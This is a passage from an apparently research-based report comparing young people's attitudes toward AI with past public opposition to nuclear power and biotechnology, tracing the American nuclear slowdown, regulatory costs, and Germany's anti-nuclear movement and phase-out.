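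Japan's Fukushima reactor accident of 2011 was far more dramatic, but it had a different result. *Factors Showing That Young Japanese Are More Positive* (Kitada, 2024) found that after the accident young people were more favourable to nuclear power than their elders. People in their twenties in 2024 were about 7 to 16 when the accident happened, so many were in or near their impressionable years. But they followed the news less, knew fewer negative facts about nuclear power, and tended to accept it as part of the existing order. A frightening event apparently has to hold young people's attention before it can shape their views. AI is more likely to hold their attention than a power station, since half of Gen Z uses it every week.

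In the United States, the evidence conflicts. *Will a new climate-conscious generation embrace advances in nuclear technology?* (Rasch, 2024) summarises a survey in which Americans born in the 1990s or later were less likely to oppose nuclear energy. Yet in a survey by the climate organisation ecoAmerica (2024), support was lowest among people aged 18 to 24, at 39%, and highest among those aged 65 and over, at 71%. Many in the oldest group were young adults in 1979, when the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned many Americans against nuclear power. If the Danish pattern held everywhere, they should be among the firmest opponents. The 39% may partly reflect young people who have no opinion, but that would not explain the high support among the oldest group.

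The confusion is likely because most people have no strong attitude to preserve. According to *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), few Americans hold strong opinions on nuclear energy, and long-term swings in its popularity follow how scarce people think energy is, rather than how risky they think reactors are. Opinion of AI could move the same way. If people come to feel they need it, for medical advice or to keep a small business going, they may accept it without deciding it is safe.

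### Did scepticism about biotechnology last?

Rousseliere and Rousselière (2016), in *Decomposing the effects of time on the social acceptability of biotechnology*, jointly estimated age, period and cohort effects on attitudes to biotechnology, which includes genetically modified crops. They used Eurobarometer surveys, the European Union's regular opinion polls, going back to 1991, and allowed for differences between countries. Their models gave similar results on different parts of the data and suggested that stage of life is important, though, as with all such models, the split between the three effects rests partly on assumptions. If attitudes to biotechnology do vary with stage of life, people's views at 20 are a poor guide to their views at 50.

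Canadian support for biotechnology rose too much for generational replacement to be the main cause, so many adults must have changed their minds. *Evolving Consumer Acceptance of Biotechnology Applications in Canada* (Herath, 2013) reports that support rose from 51% in 2000 to 70% in 2011, while opposition fell from 37% to 19%. At 1.6% a year, about 18% of the adult population would have been replaced in that time. Even if every newcomer had been a supporter and nobody they replaced had been, support would have risen by 18 points, one less than it actually did.

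Canadians did so even though they became less familiar with the regulation of biotechnology, and less confident in it, between 2001 and 2011. Nor did they become noticeably more familiar with biotechnology itself. The surveys asked about biotechnology in general, including its medical uses, so they may overstate how far people had accepted modified food. But they suggest that scepticism can fade even when the argument over safety is unresolved.

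In Europe, the share of people concerned about genetically modified ingredients in food fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, according to ISAAA's *Europeans Now Less Skeptic About GMOs* (2020). ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, and pollsters may have worded the question differently in the two years, so the true fall could be smaller. If it was close to that size, generational replacement again explains only part of it.

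Denmark is therefore the clearest case of early scepticism lasting, but it lasted only as a difference between generations, while the country as a whole became less sceptical. If AI follows the same course, the anger of today's young adults is more likely to soften than to harden.

### Jobs could make AI different

Unlike nuclear power and genetically modified crops, AI might threaten the careers of most young people. If each new group of graduates found fewer openings because of AI, each would have its own reason to resent it. This period effect would look much like a cohort effect if it recurred often enough.

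Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 think that they or someone they know has already lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The figure could be this high even if few people had lost their jobs to AI. If 1% of people had, and the losses were spread evenly, someone who knew 30 people would have about a one in four chance of knowing at least one who had lost a job this way.

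Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) notes that research suggests job losses to AI are far rarer than people think. Remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may also explain weak hiring among young office workers. Graduates struggling to find work can't easily tell which of these is responsible, and AI is the explanation they see in the headlines. If hiring recovers, some of their resentment of AI will probably fade, whatever caused the slump.

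Young people's fear of AI is also part of a wider pessimism. In the Harvard Youth Poll of 2,024 Americans aged 18 to 29 in autumn 2026, 64% called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). Peck and Talev's *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026) reports that even more said the same of rising prices (79%) and the power of large corporations (68%). Only 9% thought the country was heading in the right direction, the lowest figure in the poll's history. People this pessimistic are likely to expect harm from any new technology, so a better economy could improve their opinion of AI even if AI stayed the same.

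### What young people can slow down

Young people have less influence in elections than their numbers suggest. Only 33% of the Harvard respondents said they would definitely vote in the November 2026 midterms, down from 40% before the 2018 and 2022 midterms. According to Peck and Talev, most of the decline since 2022 came from Republicans, 34% of whom said they would definitely vote, compared with 50% of Democrats. These figures reflect intentions rather than actual votes, but they give Democratic candidates more reason than Republican ones to court young people who are angry about AI. Even Democratic candidates would probably talk about prices first. The Harvard Crimson reports that among registered young people with at least an even chance of voting, 91% said the cost of living was important to their vote and 88% said the same of government corruption.

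Young people could slow the *use* of AI more directly by avoiding it, but so far their use has only levelled off. Gallup found that 19% of Gen Z never use AI, about the same as in 2025. It contrasts their flat use with that of workers in general, whose share of working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%. Among Gen Z pupils still at school, 52% expect to need AI if they go on to further study, up from 47% a year earlier, and 48% expect to need it in their careers. Students who resent AI will probably keep using it if they think their degree depends on it.

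## Nuclear power in the United States

American electricity companies ordered an average of 23 nuclear reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. By 1979 they had stopped ordering, and they did not start again for about thirty years. The boom ended largely because the country needed far less new electricity than its utilities had expected. Many people blame the decline on public opposition after the accident at Three Mile Island, but the boom was over by then. Opponents did stop a few plants, and the safety rules that followed their campaigns and the accident made many others slower and more expensive to build.

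### The boom in orders

According to Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?* (2016), civilian nuclear power received a major boost in 1963 when a New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale plant from General Electric. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse then sold a number of plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but the low prices persuaded other utilities that reactors were ready for the market. Orders soared in 1966 and 1967 and peaked in 1973.

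In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Actual capacity that year was about 100 gigawatts. Still, GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 110 licensed plants at the end of 1988, supplying about a fifth of the nation's electricity.

### The first opponents

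Early protests were local. In California, residents fought a plant planned at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault, and the utility abandoned it in 1964. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Industry's Record of Public Engagement* (2022) that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) rarely held public hearings until a permit for an experimental reactor near Detroit caused an outcry. The industry welcomed the hearings, expecting more information to reassure people. But in the mid-1960s the AEC's safety advisers concluded that a meltdown in one of the new, larger plants could release radioactivity outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and critics could now raise this risk at the hearings.

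The nuclear industry's first big legal defeat came in 1971. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Maryland's Chesapeake Bay, sued the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency had to weigh the environmental effects of every plant it licensed. The court did not forbid any reactor, but *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the AEC had to rewrite its procedures and that the ruling affected 88 reactors already in permitting, construction or licensing.

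The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, says in its essay *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that licensing stopped for two years. It adds that reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more than earlier ones. Some of that difference probably has other causes, such as rising wages. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, regulators cleared the backlog by issuing 13 operating licences in ten months of 1974. The ruling therefore explains a delay in the early 1970s better than it explains the collapse in orders after 1973.

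### California's vote and California's law

Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. By then, Wellock says, opponents had largely given up on federal officials and turned to states, counties and referendums.

Nuclear opponents' most ambitious attempt was California's Proposition 15 of June 1976. It would have restricted new plants and gradually shut down existing ones unless the legislature was satisfied about safety, waste and compensation for accidents. About two-thirds of voters rejected it, and voters in six other states turned down similar measures that November.

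California voters rejected a measure that threatened existing reactors, but days before the vote the legislature had passed a milder alternative. One of its laws barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose permanently of high-level radioactive waste. The condition addressed a real risk, but no utility could meet it, because only the federal government could provide the disposal. Half a century later the country still has no permanent repository, so the halt on new plants has been open-ended. San Diego's utility dropped its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after the legislature refused to exempt it.

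The industry challenged California's law because only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state had given an economic reason for it: a plant with nowhere to put its waste might become very expensive. Opponents in other states could use the same argument.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments misled the operators into cutting back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) notes that the accident had no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

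The accident nevertheless frightened people. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened less than two weeks earlier. The plant's owner first said that the accident was not serious and posed no risk of a meltdown, but the NRC then said that a meltdown was possible. In a New York Times poll, 36% of respondents believed that the accident would produce a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot do.

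Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at about 45%. Support recovered somewhat within a few months, then fell again, partly because an official report put the accident back in the news.

A 15-point drop is large, but it left the country divided over nuclear power rather than united against it. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) found that opposition rose after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), but that opinion had returned to general ambivalence several years after each accident. In 2019, forty years after Three Mile Island, Gallup found 49% in favour and 49% opposed, according to the Manhattan Institute. Opinion this evenly split cannot by itself explain three decades without a reactor order.

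Some of the opposition has little to do with the risk of accidents. The National Academies describe an experiment in which 1,226 Americans chose a mix of energy sources for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. All saw the same figures on each source's performance, emissions, deaths and illness, but only half saw the sources' names. People who did not know which source was nuclear gave it about 26% of the supply, compared with about 19% among those who did. Better safety statistics would probably not close that gap, since both groups saw the same figures.

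### Shoreham

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plans for evacuating the area around each plant, and it normally relied on state and local governments to help write them. This gave those governments a way to obstruct a plant at the end of construction, after the utility had spent almost all the money.

When the Long Island Lighting Company announced its Shoreham nuclear plant, east of New York City, in the 1960s, it expected to pay less than $100 million. The final bill was about $6 billion. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that people could not safely evacuate that part of the crowded island and refused to take part in evacuation planning. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The company finished the plant and tested it at low power, but by the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted a full licence in 1989, the company had agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar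 so that the state could dismantle it. Long Island's electricity customers paid much of the cost through their bills for decades.

Shoreham is the clearest American case of public opposition stopping a reactor, but it was unusual. Massachusetts tried a similar refusal against the Seabrook plant, just across its border in New Hampshire. By then the NRC had changed its rules to let a utility submit its own evacuation plan, and Seabrook opened in 1990. Most of Shoreham's cost increase came from years of redesign, delay and poor management. If the plant had stayed near its original budget, it would have been running long before anyone asked for an evacuation plan.

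### Did public opposition kill nuclear power?

In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) state the common view that the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear energy, halted the growth of the reactor fleet and led to decades of stagnation.

The decline in American reactor orders began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998) records that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and that they placed their last order in 1978. They cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered in 1975 and 1976 combined, and another eight in 1977. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

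This means the accident didn't start the decline, but opponents of nuclear power may still have contributed to it, since they had been fighting it in court since before 1971 and through ballot measures since 1976. Judging their role requires knowing what else was happening to utilities in the mid-1970s. Koomey and Hultman describe several other developments in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*

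The biggest reason utilities abandoned reactors was slower growth in demand for electricity. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, but after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%. A utility planning in 1973 for 1983 would have needed 97% more electricity at 7% annual growth, but only 34% more at 3%. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20% more capacity than their customers need at the busiest hour. By 1975 the national figure was 35%, and it stayed between 30% and 41% through 1984. A company with that much spare capacity has little reason to finish a reactor, regardless of local opinion about radiation.

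High interest rates, which peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, also hit nuclear plants hard, because most of the cost of their electricity is construction, which utilities have to pay for before they sell any power. Utilities had made matters worse by building larger reactors before they had learned from the smaller ones, and by starting construction with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 law also opened electricity generation to independent companies. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner whom Koomey quotes, thinks this was decisive, because in a competitive market investors rather than electricity customers pay for cost overruns.

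GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) reached a similar conclusion. It listed five main reasons: slower growth in demand, difficulty raising money, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power, and construction problems such as a shortage of skilled workers. Public opposition contributed to at least two of the five. By 1989, GAO was citing both strong public opposition and increased costs as obstacles to new plants.

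Opposition and economics also affected each other, so no one can say exactly how much each was to blame. Licensing delays made reactors more expensive, which raised electricity prices and encouraged customers to use less. But even without the protests, utilities would have had far more plants on order than they needed, and would probably have cancelled most of their latest orders. Wellock says that state and local campaigns often succeeded, but that most rejected or closed plants failed for economic reasons.

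This timing affects estimates of the harm the backlash caused. Poberejsky and Gex calculate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths if it had displaced fossil fuels. Coal smoke kills people, and a country that builds fewer reactors may burn more coal. But not all of those deaths should be attributed to the accident, because utilities were already dropping reactors from their plans before it happened.

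### How much did safety rules add to the cost?

Opponents could still have done great damage indirectly, through rules that made reactors too expensive. Three research groups have measured the rise in cost, and they disagree about its causes partly because they measured different things.

Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated the cost of electricity from each of 99 American reactors, including construction, financing and operation. They found that the industry's cost forecasts for its next generation of reactors were well below what earlier reactors had typically cost. The study is useful for checking optimistic forecasts, but it does not estimate how much of the increase in costs was due to safety rules.

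In a 2016 study of 58% of the reactors ever built worldwide, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. In the United States, these costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants completed after the Three Mile Island accident, in 2010 dollars. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The researchers attributed a significant part of these increases to licensing, regulatory delay and changes to half-built plants.

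If new rules had caused that whole difference, they would account for about 64% of the price of the later plants. The true share must be lower, because some utilities also deliberately slowed construction when they no longer needed the power. Costs were also rising before the accident. The Cato Institute reports that construction costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

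In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticized the original study for leaving out interest, not publishing its data and relying on French figures that understate the true cost. They also rejected its suggestion that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear power, because South Korea was the only country in the data where costs fell in the modern era, and those figures came from the country's own nuclear utility. But they fully agreed that Three Mile Island raised American costs through regulation. Including interest would strengthen that point, because delays add to the interest a builder pays on borrowed money.

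The most detailed evidence comes from Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. For one common Westinghouse design, they took 61 categories of cost from a federal database and calculated how much each contributed to the total increase between 1976 and 1987:

category's contribution = (its cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976) ÷ (total cost in 1987 − total cost in 1976)

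Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, contributed 72% of the cost increase. The reactor design had stayed the same, so the extra money went mainly on organising the work. The database's explanation lists new safety standards, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Most of these factors involve regulation, but the researchers could not quantify its share of the increase for the whole plant.

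They could do so only for the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They traced about 30% of that increase to safety inspectors and quality checks interfering with work on site. About another 30% came from changes in design and technology, some of which had safety aims, and most of the rest came from declining performance on site that no rule had required. Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) applies the 30% figure to whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the study does not support this, because the part of the containment building that it modelled made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost. The institute also cites a 1980 estimate that new regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s raised plant costs by 176%. Safety rules were clearly a major cause of the increase, but nobody has established whether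 they caused most of it.

### How a safety rule becomes a brake

A rule known before construction starts may add little delay, because engineers can design for it. American reactor builders rarely had that advantage, because regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

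A new fire rule might require a pipe to be rerouted through a steel beam. Changing the route on a drawing takes an afternoon. If the beam is already in place, workers may have to cut it, strengthen it or redesign the whole pipe system while other crews wait, on a nuclear site that could employ 5,000 people. A 1980 survey found that craft workers lost 5.75 hours a week to redoing work, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 11 to waiting for tools and materials. Regulators often caused the rework, but managers were usually responsible for missing tools.

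Quality checks slowed even small changes. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, when two components interfered with each other, the crew had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer, and wait for an approved drawing. Each case took days or weeks, and there were thousands of them. Because nobody could predict how much work a plant would require, builders asked for contracts that reimbursed all their costs, which gave them less reason to save money.

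Licensing delayed plants both before and after construction, because the owner needed one permit to start building and a separate licence to operate. A dispute over the operating licence could hold up a plant that was ready to run. The shortest construction times rose from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s, according to the Institute for Progress.

Delay costs money even when nobody is working, because interest keeps accruing. If a plant needs $1 billion of labour and materials, spent evenly and all borrowed at 10%, its owner will owe about $1.28 billion when it opens after five years of construction, or about $1.87 billion after twelve. At the same interest rate, a finished $5 billion plant that stands idle costs $500 million a year. Longer construction also makes it more likely that another new rule will arrive before the plant is finished.

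A safety rule that a company can in principle satisfy may slow a technology almost as much as a ban if the requirements keep changing while the company tries to meet them. France had the same kind of reactor as the United States and a strong central builder, and it consistently completed each reactor in its early series in 65 to 90 months. Pielke notes that by the late 1970s, American plants routinely needed 150 to 200 months.

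### Did the rules fix real defects?

Koomey argues that some of the later expense of nuclear reactors was the cost of making them safe, which earlier prices had left out. Designers had not considered earthquakes until the Bodega Bay dispute, and they did not learn how widespread tornado risk was until a company applied to build in a tornado-prone area. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables that controlled its safety systems. In 1981, engineers found that a mix-up at Diablo Canyon had put earthquake protection in the wrong places. Experts had also considered a meltdown extremely unlikely, but one occurred at Three Mile Island after the industry had run reactors for a fairly short time.

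In his Breakthrough Institute essay, Nordhaus accepts that some changes after the accident probably improved safety. But he argues that the gains were small because the technology was already very safe, since Three Mile Island caused no detectable harm to anyone's health even without those changes. This is a strong argument against rules that pursue ever smaller doses of radiation, but a weaker one against rules that prevent meltdowns, because the accident destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months, and the cleanup took more than a decade. Plant owners had their own reasons to want fewer accidents, and in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Some of the industry's later safety improvement may be due to these inspections rather than to the NRC.

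The reasonable complaint is about how regulators introduced the rules. Fireproof cables would have protected a plant just as well if its builders had known to install them from the start.

### The revival

Support for nuclear power has recovered since 2019, when Americans were evenly split. Gallup found 61% in favour in 2025, close to its record high, and Pew found that 59% wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. Unlike Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, the United States never adopted a national phase-out, so it has none to reverse.

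States have been removing barriers to nuclear power. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia lifted theirs between 2016 and 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors in a 2023 law and large ones in a law signed in January 2026. California's legislature, which passed the 1976 waste law, voted in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon running past its planned closure.

Federal changes have focused on the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 capped some of the fees it charges applicants. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. The order also called for clearer limits on design changes during construction. Pielke considers such changes the costliest regulatory tool of the years after Three Mile Island, and the cost studies support this part of the order best.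 The 18-month deadline is riskier because it puts the same pressure on the NRC whether or not an application is sound.

The revival also reflects demand that vanished in the 1970s and has now returned, partly because of AI. According to Physics Today, Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 restarted in 1985 and closed in 2019. In September 2024 its owner announced it would reopen the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centers.

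New reactors remain expensive despite public support. The two units that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion in total, up from an initial estimate of $14 billion. Pielke, citing a Department of Energy report, attributes the overrun to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and an inexperienced workforce, as the country had hardly built a reactor in thirty years. The second unit went more smoothly because the workers had gained experience building the first.

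## Nuclear power in Germany

Germany's opponents of nuclear power won a national ban. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reports that 37 reactors supplied up to 30% of the country's electricity from 1961 onwards. The last three closed in April 2023 because the law required it, regardless of their safety record. American opponents mostly achieved delays and stricter rules. The Germans achieved more largely because they formed a party that eventually joined the government.

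### The occupation at Wyhl

On the morning of 18 February 1975, about 300 people walked onto a reactor site outside Wyhl, a wine-growing village in the south-west of West Germany, and stopped every machine within an hour. Construction had just begun. Most of the protesters were middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, and many were conservatives, according to *The New Watch on the Rhine* (Milder, 2013), published by the Environment & Society Portal.

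The winegrowers feared for their harvests, partly because steam from the cooling towers might block the sun. Left-wing students from nearby Freiburg saw the reactor as a project of big business and an overbearing state. Scientists from the city supplied technical arguments, and French villagers from across the Rhine joined in because they lived just as close. *Environmentalists Protest the Building of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl*, a contemporary account in German History in Documents and Images, describes a public meeting where the audience applauded any opponent of the plant as "one of us". By then the opponents had collected 95,000 signatures.

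*Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics* (Milder, 2015) argues that the coalition against the reactor broadened when local people, angry at how officials were treating them, began to see it as an issue of democracy as well as farming. That view could unite winegrowers and Marxist students even if they agreed on nothing else.

In March 1975 the state government suspended the building permit. The occupiers left in 1976 after the government promised not to restart work before a final court decision. A court banned construction in 1977. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the judges cited flaws in the design and denied that public opposition had influenced them. A higher court overturned the ban in 1982, but the state's premier then said the region didn't need the electricity yet, and the plant was never built. Slower growth in electricity demand helped opponents here,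 as it had in the United States.

Activists from across western Europe visited Wyhl and tried to copy the occupation there, with little success. It had followed four years of protests and alliance building along the Rhine, including a week-long trial occupation in Switzerland. The police had also learned from Wyhl. At Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany, attempted occupations turned into battles with the police. Utilities completed both plants, which ran until the end of 2021, when they closed under a national law.

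### A party of their own

In the 1970s every party in the Bundestag, the national parliament, supported nuclear power, so voters who opposed it had no party there to vote for. In 1980 activists founded the Greens. At first they included both conservative environmentalists and former communists, but the best-known conservative, Herbert Gruhl, left in 1981 and others followed. The party continued to oppose nuclear power, but the left-right alliance formed at Wyhl did not last within it.

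Germany elects its parliament by proportional representation, so a party that wins at least 5% of the vote gets roughly the same share of seats. In 1983 the Greens won 5.6% of the vote and 27 seats. A party with 5.6% spread evenly across the United States would win no seats in Congress. Being in parliament gave the Greens salaries, staff and airtime, and they had good reason to keep talking about reactors in years when most voters were focused on other issues.

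The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 brought the anti-nuclear cause a much larger ally, the Social Democrats (SPD), the main centre-left party. That summer the SPD resolved to give up nuclear power within ten years. Many of its voters worked in industry and worried about jobs and electricity prices, so the party wanted a slower and more orderly exit than the Greens did.

Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that opponents also used the courts and the states effectively, helped by legal requirements on the disposal of nuclear waste. The waste issue was as useful for blocking nuclear power in Germany as in California. Ernst Albrecht, the conservative premier of Lower Saxony, tried to establish a permanent repository at the village of Gorleben, but hundreds of thousands of people joined the struggle against it and it was never built.

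### The law of 2002 and its reversals

In the 1998 election, the SPD won 298 of 669 seats and the Greens won 47. The SPD needed a partner to govern, and the Greens' conditions included ending nuclear power. In 2000 the two parties agreed with the power companies to phase it out gradually, and the government signed the final agreement in June 2001, as Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd. Żałują decyzji sprzed 25 lat* (2026) recounts.

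The resulting law of 2002 banned new commercial reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, equivalent to about 32 years of operation in total. The Greens got a legal end to nuclear power, the SPD avoided a sudden shock to industry, and the companies could run most plants long enough to recover their investment. The ban on new reactors had little effect on the companies, because none of them had started building one since 1982.

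The bargain lasted until the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian allies, the CSU, formed a government with the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). In late 2010 they extended the lives of older reactors by eight years and of newer ones by fourteen, but kept the ban on new plants.

A few months later, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel, a physicist who had backed the extension, ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. On 27 March voters in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, ended 58 years of CDU rule and gave Germany its first Green state premier. Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk, and the election gave her party another reason to change course.

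In June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to restore the phase-out, this time with a fixed closing date for each plant. World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'* lists eight reactors that closed immediately. The other nine closed in stages.

The government's reactor safety experts reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. The plants still had to close, because the phase-out banned them regardless of how safe they were. The ban also gave owners less reason to invest in safety. Plants normally had to undergo a thorough safety review every ten years, but the law exempted those that would close soon after their next review was due, so the last three reactors had gone 14 years without one when they shut down.

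### Why France kept building

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. People in all four countries had similar objections to reactors, but their protests took different forms and had different results. Kitschelt argues that this was because political institutions largely determine how a movement acts and what it can achieve.

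He classified countries by how open their politics was to new demands and by how well their governments could carry out the policies they chose. Openness depends on factors such as the number of parties and the independence of the legislature. A government can carry out policy better if it is centralised, controls the energy industry, and rarely faces interference from the courts.

| | Strong capacity to carry out policy | Weak capacity to carry out policy |
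|---|---|---|
| **Open to new demands** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to new demands** | France | West Germany |

Kitschelt expected opponents to work through parties, hearings and referendums in an open political system, and to turn to demonstrations and occupations in a closed one, where they would also be more likely to demand changes to the system itself. A government with strong capacity to carry out policy can change course if opponents persuade it, or build anyway if they don't. A weak government may be unable to do either, so opponents obstruct its plans without getting a different policy adopted.

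West Germany around 1980 fits this description of stalemate. The established parties wanted reactors, but state governments issued the permits and independent courts could suspend them. Opponents of nuclear power were shut out by those parties, so they started their own.

Institutions made a difference to the outcome of anti-nuclear protests on the upper Rhine. The region's first mass protest against a reactor took place in 1971 at Fessenheim, on the French bank about 30 kilometres upstream of Wyhl. Many of the same people opposed both plants, but France opened two reactors at Fessenheim in the late 1970s and ran them until 2020.

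The French government launched a huge nuclear building programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament, and a single state-owned company, EDF, carried it out. Protest was as widespread as in Germany. In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of a reactor at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed one of them. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (Boyle, 1998) found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France, West Germany and the United States, so a lack of lawsuits does not explain why the French opponents failed.

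French opponents of nuclear power also had less chance of getting into parliament, because France elects its deputies in single-member districts. In 1993 its environmental parties won more than 7% of the first-round vote and no seats. The movement's two main successes depended on allies in government. François Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany after winning the presidency in 1981, and the Creys-Malville reactor closed after the Greens joined a Socialist-led government in 1997. France still operates 57 reactors.

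Kitschelt's theory explains these movements' methods and early results better than their eventual results. Sweden seemed to have changed course by 1986, because its parliament had promised after a 1980 referendum to close every reactor by 2010. Sweden later dropped the plan and still runs six reactors. West Germany's stalemate ended in a complete ban. Institutions made that ban possible, but Chernobyl, Fukushima and a few close elections determined when it came and how strict it was.

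Later comparisons also give institutions a smaller role. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared 18 wealthy countries in the period before Chernobyl. He found that public opinion, conflict among political elites and the feasibility of a movement's aims mattered as well as institutions, and that how much they mattered depended on the movement's goal. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

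### What the phase-out cost

The best-known estimate of the phase-out's costs comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They studied the years after Fukushima, when Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Using hourly records from power plants, they trained a machine learning model to estimate how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated the extra generating costs and put a price on the additional carbon emissions and deaths from air pollution.

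Jarvis and colleagues estimate the cost to society of Germany's nuclear phase-out at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly because burning fossil fuels raises the risk of death. People often quote higher figures from a 2019 version of the paper, in which they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year and attributed over 70% of it to deaths from air pollution. In *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), the economics blog Marginal Revolution spread that version's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

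The 2019 figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death, and halving that value would cut the total cost by more than a third. Air pollution mostly kills people who are already old or ill, so counting lost years of life instead of lost lives would probably give a lower cost.

It is also hard to know what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors running. The government that negotiated the phase-out also introduced generous subsidies for wind and solar power. If Germany would have built fewer wind farms had it kept its reactors, the estimate is too high. The European Union also caps carbon emissions from power stations, so some of the extra German emissions may have been offset elsewhere. The main finding still holds, because the cap does not limit soot and Germany still had plenty of coal plants that could run harder when the reactors closed.

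Taxpayers bore a further cost in 2021, when the government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the closures.

### What it gained

The phase-out removed the risk of a reactor accident on German soil and stopped the plants from producing more waste. In the German Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026), Schneider says this made Germany "a much safer place". He argues that nuclear power still depends on subsidies after three-quarters of a century, while wind and solar power are affordable and leave no radioactive waste. His party colleague Nina Scheer (2026), in *Wiedereinstieg in Atomenergie ist teurer Irrweg*, also cites the danger of war, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made easier to imagine.

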